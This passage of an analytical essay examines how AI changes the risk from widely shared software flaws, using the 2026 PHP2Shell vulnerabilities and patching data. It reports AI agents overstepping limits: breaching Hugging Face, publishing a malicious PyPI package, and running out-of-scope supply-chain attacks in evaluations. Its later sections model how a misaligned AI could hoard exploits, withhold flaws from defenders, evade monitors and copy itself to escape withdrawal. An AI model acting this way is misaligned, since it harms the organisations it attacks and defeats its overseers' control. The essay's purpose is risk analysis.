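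Another reason, according to Tom's Hardware, is that the attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP on the target. VulnCheck's exploit weakens this explanation too, because it worked without adjustment on all 17 releases from 8.4.10 to 8.4.26. Still, those releases all belong to one branch of PHP, and two servers with the same version can differ in their extensions and in how they allocate memory.

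The confirmed risk also depends on how a server runs PHP. Hacktron, a security company that uses AI to find flaws, reports in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that researchers had confirmed both attacks on servers that load PHP directly into the Apache web server. They had confirmed only the second attack on servers that run PHP as a separate service. For two other common setups, the only evidence of risk came from reading the source code.

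These differences may explain why attackers compromised firewalls and gateways but not WordPress sites. Each website owner or host uses a somewhat different combination of PHP version, extensions and web server. A firewall maker ships the same combination to every customer, so attackers who adapt an exploit to one device can reuse it on the others. According to Entrevue, the security company Tenable similarly thought the attacks were hard to carry out on a large scale but could affect many devices with the same software. If so, PHP is less of a monoculture than its 70% share suggests, but it includes smaller groups of more uniform systems, such as one maker's firewalls.

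Filtering probably helped as well. Cloudflare and similar services inspect requests before they reach a website, and they updated their rules as new attacks appeared. PHP2Shell is hard to filter because, as Fastly explains, there is no fixed text to look for. The attacker only has to make a request fail at the wrong moment, which many different requests can do.

Some break-ins may have gone undetected. An attacker can run commands through these flaws without leaving a file on the disk, and the Check Point attackers tampered with the firewalls' logs. Japan's computer emergency team warned that a lack of traces does not prove a server is safe. According to Clubic's *Palo Alto corrige une faille Linux exploitée par des pirates*, a patch does not remove a backdoor that an intruder has already installed. A server that Censys counts as patched may therefore still be under an intruder's control.

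Experts disagree about what the low number means. Three weeks after the release, Card said he had seen no intelligence suggesting mass exploitation, although he accepted that earlier break-ins might still come to light. ITPro reports that some specialists considered the threat overblown. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* rejects that view, arguing that the exploit is reliable once adapted to a target, although adapting it takes serious skill. Card may well be right about October 2026, but his conclusion would not hold for long if AI systems could do the adapting.

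### What AI changes

Hacktron gave five AI models the same working exploit and tested whether they could adapt it to a copy of MediaWiki, set up as it would be in real use but isolated from the Internet.

| Model | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded in 6 hours 10 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | Ran code on a local copy, but not on the remote target after more than 20 hours |
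| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Did not achieve the memory leak, the first step |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Did not achieve the memory leak |

The result covers one exploit and one target, and Hacktron has a commercial interest in the abilities of AI. But if it holds for other targets, the work that protected most websites in October takes the best models an afternoon, and an attacker could run many copies of a model at once. Hacktron thinks attackers have not done this partly because providers vet and monitor access to their strongest models. It also points out that break-ins are hard to turn into money and can lead to prison.

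AI sped up discovery too. Calif's researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol and had a working attack 12 days after the audit began. PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem for two years. Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same cause on the same day, so others with similar tools could probably have found it too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) objects that without AI, nobody might ever have exploited the flaws. That would be a good argument for leaving such flaws alone if only their discoverers had access to AI. Human judgement still mattered because, as Card notes, a person decided where to look.

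Repair improved much less. The patch took 71 days from the report of 11 August, about six times as long as Calif took to find the attack. The PHP team used Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports and group those with the same cause, but the Foundation stressed that a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Much of the delay came from choosing a repair that would not break other people's programs. An AI system can test more candidate repairs, but someone still has to decide which programs a repair may break.

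More discoveries also mean more work for the maintainers. The Foundation's executive director, Elizabeth Barron, is its only full-time employee, and 14 contractors, most of them part-time, do the rest of the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). Since July the security team had published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. On 19 November it released patches for 18 more flaws. Seven were critical, including one that the security firm Depthfirst found with AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

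Each new critical flaw makes everyone vulnerable again. PHP publishes security releases every four weeks. Suppose each release fixed a new critical flaw, 20% of systems stayed unpatched, and the number of unpatched systems among the rest halved every ten days. Averaged over the four weeks, about 55% of systems would be vulnerable to the latest flaw. The November flaws were less dangerous than this example implies, because attackers can use them only against unusual set-ups. Serious flaws in old code may also become rarer as researchers find and repair them, which is the main reason to hope that AI will favour defenders in the long run.

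### One repair for everyone

Common code has to be repaired only once. The developers who fixed PHP also fixed the problem for WordPress, Drupal and MediaWiki. If each project had used its own language, each would have needed its own auditors, and a small project might never have found any.

OpenAI organised its part of the work through Patch the Planet, which gives researchers the company's models to look for flaws in widely used open-source software. Calif is a founding partner and audited PHP at the Foundation's request. OpenAI says it then coordinated researchers, PHP's maintainers, security companies and government agencies for two months. It calls the present a "Defender's Window", a limited period in which defenders can use the best models before attackers have equally good ones. OpenAI sells those models and so has an interest in this account, but the PHP case broadly fits it. Defenders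 had at least two months' head start on most attackers, though apparently not on whoever was behind the attempt of 17 October.

A head start for maintainers does not help owners who never install the patch. The fastest way to patch their systems is to update them automatically. For wp2shell, WordPress forced automatic updates, although it did not say whether these reached sites whose owners had turned updating off. Hosting companies could also patch PHP for all their customers at once.

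Patching takes longer when PHP is part of another product. A firewall maker has to take the patch, test it, build it into its own update and send that to customers, who then have to install it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that PHP is often an invisible component of other software, so organisations may not know that they run it. On 26 October CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with the flaws by 29 October. Such an order can shorten the half-life, but only for systems that the agencies know about.

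### Repairing AI models

The provider of a hosted AI model, like the operator of any shared service, can fix it for all customers at once. In the patching formula, this leaves no tail of unpatched customers unless the provider keeps old versions available. But if the provider needs thirty days, every customer is exposed for thirty days, whereas most owners of ordinary software could have installed a patch by then.

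Repairing a model is also less certain to work than repairing a program. PHP's developers could find and change the lines of code that left a record unfinished, but there are no such lines behind a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in an email. The provider can add a filter quickly or spend longer training the model further. Both usually make the attack less likely to work but don't rule it out, because an attacker can adapt new injections to the repaired model, as Kurakin and colleagues found. If a repair cuts an injection's success rate from 20% to 1%, a message sent to 1,000 companies still works at about ten of them.

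The developer of an open model can publish corrected weights but can't recall the old ones. Every company that runs its own copy has to notice the new version, download it and test it. A company that has fine-tuned the old weights also has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new ones. This is much like moving a website off PHP 7.4, and some companies will put it off for the same reasons. Open weights do let outsiders help, as CloudLinux did for old versions of PHP. A specialist could sell a repaired version of an open model that its developer has abandoned, but only the developer could repair a hosted model.

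All this assumes that the person running the model wants the repair. A company whose email assistant follows strangers' instructions has good reason to install it, but someone who uses a model to write exploits will keep a copy that still writes them. A hosted provider can close that person's account or train the model to refuse. With open weights, the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so the unpatched share among those who use the model to write exploits stays at 100%.

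GLM 5.3 completed part of the PHP exploit in Hacktron's test. If a later open model can do the rest, its developer won't be able to withdraw that ability, and anyone with enough computing power will be able to adapt the exploit to one server after another. The damage will depend largely on how many of the old PHP installations are still running by then.

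## What a misaligned AI could do with shared flaws

As far as anyone knows, people chose which PHP servers to attack in October 2026 and decided what to do with them afterwards. A misaligned AI would pick its own targets for its own ends, such as getting computing power that its developer can't switch off. The argument that it could use shared flaws to gain a hold on much of society has five premises:

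1. The AI finds flaws in widely shared software before defenders do.
2. It keeps them secret until it is ready.
3. It uses them at nearly the same time, on systems that differ from one another.
4. The access it gains lasts and serves its aims.
5. It acts before defenders repair or disconnect the systems.

All five premises must hold for the full scenario to happen. If each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five would be 33%. At 50% each, it would be 3%. Nobody has measured these chances, and they probably rise together, because an AI that beats every defender at finding flaws is likely to be good at hiding and working fast too. A premise can also hold in part. If patches block half of an AI's exploits, it can still carry out a smaller attack with the rest.

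### Finding the flaws first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, even though researchers had tested it more thoroughly than most software. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider full control of certain file servers.

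Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it exploited several zero-days that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. OpenAI reports that Astra also found and used two zero-days during a test meant to measure its skill with known flaws.

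But many of these flaws do not let an attacker take over a machine. The one in OpenBSD only lets an attacker crash it, and Carlini and colleagues thought the one in FFmpeg would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them after several thousand scans. Its working Linux exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. The model also found a flaw in the kind of program cloud platforms use to keep their customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit for it. Astra failed to solve most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges.

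Outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's claims when the company published them, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Anthropic did hire security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of cases.

These examples also support the objection that defenders have similar AI. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to major companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers had an equally good model. Anthropic hopes this will give defenders a lasting advantage.

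If defenders and an attacker have equally capable AIs, how much the defenders' AI helps depends on whether both AIs find the same flaws. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, and the defenders' AI finds 90, which they fix. If the attacker's AI also finds 90% of flaws, but independently, it will find about nine of the remaining ten. If both sides use the same model and it always misses the same ten, the attacker will find none of them. Missing the same flaws then helps the defenders, but only if the model reports everything it finds. A misaligned model could report 85 flaws and withhold five, and defenders who relied on that model alone would not notice.

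An AI's lead in hacking ability may also be short. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. An AI exploiting its lead would have to act within months. That could still be long enough, since the PHP developers took 71 days to fix flaws they already knew about.

### Keeping them secret

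The flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD and FFmpeg went unnoticed for 16 years or more, but for most of that time nobody was searching with AI. Now that many people are, whoever finds a flaw is less likely to remain the only one who knows about it. For example, Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause of the PHP flaws on the same day.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that someone else finds and fixes a given flaw. After six months, an exploit for that flaw has a 74% chance (0.95^6) of still working. An AI that needs four exploits, one for each of four products, has only a 29% chance that all of them still work. If it has two for each product, it has a 75% chance of still being able to attack all four. Finding flaws with little effort therefore makes it easier to maintain a stock of working exploits. The 5% is only an assumption, and widespread searching with AI probably raises it. The AI must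 also store the exploits somewhere its developer won't look.

Using an exploit can expose it, because victims keep logs and researchers run decoys that record attacks. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026), and that count includes only the ones somebody noticed. If each use has a 1% chance of exposing the exploit, an AI that breaks into 100 organisations one after another has a 63% chance of exposing it.

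The risk of discovery is a strong objection to a slow campaign but a weak one to an attack on every target at once, because the damage is done by the time anyone identifies the exploit. That risk gives a patient attacker a reason to wait and strike only once. But an attacker who waits can't test the exploit on real targets, and an exploit that works on a test copy can fail elsewhere. An attack that misfired, as the first version of Code Red did, would reveal the flaw to defenders before the attacker could try again.

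### Attacking different systems at once

In AISI's tests, AI models quickly became better at attacking whole networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

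AISI then built a harder cyber range, called Zero Energy, which had separate zones for office work, administration and research and no deliberately planted way in. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

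At that rate, 1,000 copies could attack 1,000 such networks for very roughly $168,000, and half would finish within about 15 hours. Each copy would find its own route, so the networks would not need to share a flaw. If real networks were as easy to break into, an attacker could reach many organisations at once without a monoculture.

Real networks differ from Zero Energy, though. The simulation ran automated protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended. An attacker outside the network would first have to find a way in. A misaligned AI would also have to use enough computing power for 1,000 runs, about 73 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models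 process), without its provider noticing.

A smaller campaign has already happened, under human direction. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers targeted at least 19 organisations using Cairn, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out an intrusion step by step. They got in or took data at ten, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). Researchers at Palo Alto Networks believe that one person or a small team ran all 25 operations, often giving the model little more than a domain name and a one-line goal.

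The victims included a teachers' union, a standards body and a semiconductor company. The model used guessed passwords, faulty login checks, exposed cloud services and old vulnerabilities that the owners hadn't patched, and no single flaw gave access to all the victims. The researchers concluded that AI had increased the number of break-ins but not their sophistication, so ordinary precautions still work. Nineteen targets is also far from a whole society, but a person doing each step by hand could hardly have worked on that many at once.

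### Cheaper exploits and the value of diversity

Suppose it used to cost $100,000 to find an exploit for one product. An attacker could reach everyone in a monoculture for that price, but would have had to spend $400,000 if people were split among four products. If AI cuts the price to a tenth, four exploits cost $40,000, less than one used to cost.

More generally, if there are k products and each exploit costs a fraction r of its old price, the attacker pays kr times the old price of a single exploit. This total exceeds the old price only if k is greater than 1/r. With r = 0.1, k must be greater than ten, but Bradner doubted that an organisation could find more than three operating systems for its personal computers. Diversity still multiplies the cost by four at any given time, but this matters little to an attacker who can easily spend $40,000.

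This calculation covers only the cost of discovery. Suppose the attacker also has to spend $30,000 per product on testing and adapting the exploit, and AI does not reduce that. One exploit used to cost $130,000 in total. Four now cost 4 × $40,000, or $160,000, so diversity again keeps the total above the old cost. The protection diversity offers therefore depends largely on the costs that AI has not reduced.

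AI seems to be reducing several of these costs, but the evidence doesn't show that it has cut all of them tenfold. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a factor of about 2.6. Mythos Preview needed half a day and less than $1,000 to turn one known Linux flaw into an exploit. Finding new flaws cost more. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost Anthropic just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, but the most serious could only crash a machine. None of these figures is the price of a reliable exploit for taking over a chosen product remotely.

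Access and detection limit an attacker even when exploits are free. A firewall can still block an exploit, and preparing one can still alert someone. If each exploit has a 10% chance of raising an alert during preparation, preparing four has a 34% chance. An AI may also be unable to break some products at all, as Mythos Preview was when it tried to attack the Linux kernel remotely. If four products each run on a quarter of the machines, an AI that can't break one of them can't reach that quarter.

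### From access to control

An intruder with administrator rights at a hospital can read its records and shut down its computers, but can't run the hospital. Staff can unplug machines, work on paper and ignore strange orders. AISI likewise described the goal in Zero Energy, recovering one administrator's credentials, as narrow. Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test is weak evidence of how well it could handle the machinery.

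How much this objection matters depends on the AI's goal. An AI seeking money or computing power may need little more than access. An AI trying to run a power grid against its operators' wishes would need to keep control for weeks while they tried to take the grid back. An AI trying only to stop people from interfering with it might just need to shut systems down, which is much easier. CrowdStrike's faulty file disabled 8.5 million computers without giving anyone control of them.

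An intruder can keep access to a system after the flaw is patched, because patching doesn't remove backdoors or any administrator accounts the intruder created through a cloud platform's control plane. Owners can remove both by rebuilding their systems from clean backups and replacing every password and key, but this would take far longer if thousands of companies had to do it in the same week. An AI that had copied itself elsewhere would survive the clean-up, though a large model needs specialised hardware, whose owner might notice the unauthorised use.

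### The time defenders have

Patching is too slow to stop an attack that takes hours. Two days after the PHP patches came out, about four fifths of the servers that showed their version were still vulnerable. Disconnecting servers is much faster, and several governments took websites offline before the patches were available. But defenders need a warning to do this in time, and an attacker who uses a zero-day against everyone at once may not give them one.

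AISI's simulations can't show whether a model would set off alarms early enough for people to respond. Neither network had human defenders, and the April test did not penalise the model for actions that would have triggered an alert. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days".

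A fast enough AI may not need secret flaws. In November, Google described a system called exploit_agent, which it had found on a server left open to the Internet. As Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains, the system compared popular website software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not installed it. No person approved the individual attacks. The server also held stolen data. Google did not identify the operator.

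A misaligned AI that relies on publicly known flaws can reach only owners who patch their systems late, and those who update automatically are mostly safe. But it can use any serious flaw that becomes public, without having to find it first or keep it secret.

Disconnecting systems defeats an AI that wants to keep its access to them, but if the AI wants to stop public services from working, defenders cause part of the damage themselves by taking those services offline.

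### What AI agents did without permission in 2026

In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations without their developers' approval. In July the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach by agents that had left one of OpenAI's internal security tests (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

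The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). So a developer can take a week to recognise its own system as the attacker, even when the agents leave tens of thousands of messages behind. The case shows that copies of an AI can cooperate in large numbers, but it is not an example of one exploit reaching many victims, because the hundreds of agents attacked a single organisation.

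Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own security tests. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). This comes closest to one attack with many victims. But a malicious package spreads to whoever installs it, so the 15 systems did not need to share a flaw. Malicious code in a popular program such as LiteLLM can spread much further because more people install it.

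AISI reports a similar incident. While it was comparing seven models on two simulated networks, agents acted on the live Internet in 10 of the 122 runs. The most serious attempt targeted an open-source project. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its release to find out how often it would do such things. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which inserts harmful code into software that others use, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The targets were outside the scope of the task, and Astra still attacked them occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. OpenAI's filters for cyber attacks were switched off, and signs of the simulation may have changed the model's behavior.

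Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which an AI with a secret plan would be unlikely to do. An automated reply told it to use its judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval.

| Case | Organisations reached | Did one flaw open many of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's search for flaws | None | No, Anthropic reported the flaws to the software's makers |
| Zero Energy | One simulated network | No |
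| Hugging Face | One | No |
| Anthropic's security tests | Three, and a package ran on 15 systems | No shared flaw reported |
| GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks | Simulated ones only | Not in the real world |
| Cairn, under human direction | Ten | No, the flaws varied |
| exploit_agent, set up by a person | Number unknown | Probably, since it attacked unpatched copies of popular software |

A person was behind the only case that probably fits the pattern. As far as their motives are known, the agents that acted without permission were trying to complete or understand a test. Their behaviour was misaligned, because their developers would have forbidden it. But it is weak evidence that an AI would save up exploits for a long-term plan, and better evidence that developers can lose track of what their agents are doing.

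### When the shared model is the attacker

A company that lets an AI model maintain its servers has already given the model its passwords, so a misaligned model needs no exploit to get in. If thousands of companies use the same model, a single fault in its training could give every copy the same disposition to misuse its access. No attack has to transfer from one model to another, and patching ordinary software makes little difference.

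In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how such a failure might unfold. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that mainly seeks influence would also perform well, because good results lead people to give it more responsibility. Testing for good behaviour might not remove such systems, since appearing helpful is also their best way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce them. He suggested that a model might settle on doing roughly what people want before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence this way, because training changes it gradually.

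In his account, these systems behave well as long as people could recover from a widespread failure and take away the systems' influence. Eventually, society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The systems then have more to gain from controlling what comes after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack could start the collapse, because recovery is hardest at such moments. A few systems stop working as intended, which worsens the crisis and causes more to fail.

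The systems Christiano describes all respond to the same change in circumstances, so they don't have to be copies of one model or agree on a plan. Shared weights would make their responses more alike, but not identical. In AISI's simulations, the same version of GPT-6 Astra completed the supply-chain attack in fewer than a third of runs. If 1,000 companies gave it a similar opportunity and it behaved as it did in the simulations, it would complete the attack at about 290 of them.

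Random misbehavior is relatively easy to catch. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, 300 test runs have a 95% chance of revealing it. But if it misbehaves only when people can no longer recover, safe tests will not reveal it, because a test that people can stop does not create that situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges more generally that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

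Developers use several safeguards at once so that one can catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that this helps only to the extent that the safeguards fail under different conditions. If a company uses one copy of a model to maintain its servers and another to watch the first, one training fault could affect both. A monitor from another developer would help more, unless its training had given it the same fault.

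The main reply is that a provider can withdraw a hosted model everywhere with one decision, whereas patching PHP took millions of separate decisions. The closest example is from August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical hacking abilities and paused any internal work with it that lacked the required controls. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding. The pause shows that a developer will sometimes interrupt its own work, but it was much easier than withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks rely on every day, because no customer lost a service.

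Withdrawing the model is a strong response if customers can manage without it, but the provider has to notice the problem first. The copies can do damage in the meantime, and backdoors or stolen passwords remain after the copies stop running. Customers may also switch to an older model from the same family, which could have the same fault. If the model has open weights, each company has to switch off its own copy. Withdrawal also does more harm as society hands over more work to one model, so a provider may hesitate just when Christiano's scenario becomes most dangerous.

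A misaligned model that expected its provider to withdraw it would have a reason to look for shared flaws in ordinary software. It could use them to break into machines the provider does not control and try to run copies of itself there before the withdrawal. Its success would then depend on the same things as any other attacker's, including how quickly the owners of those machines noticed and shut it out.
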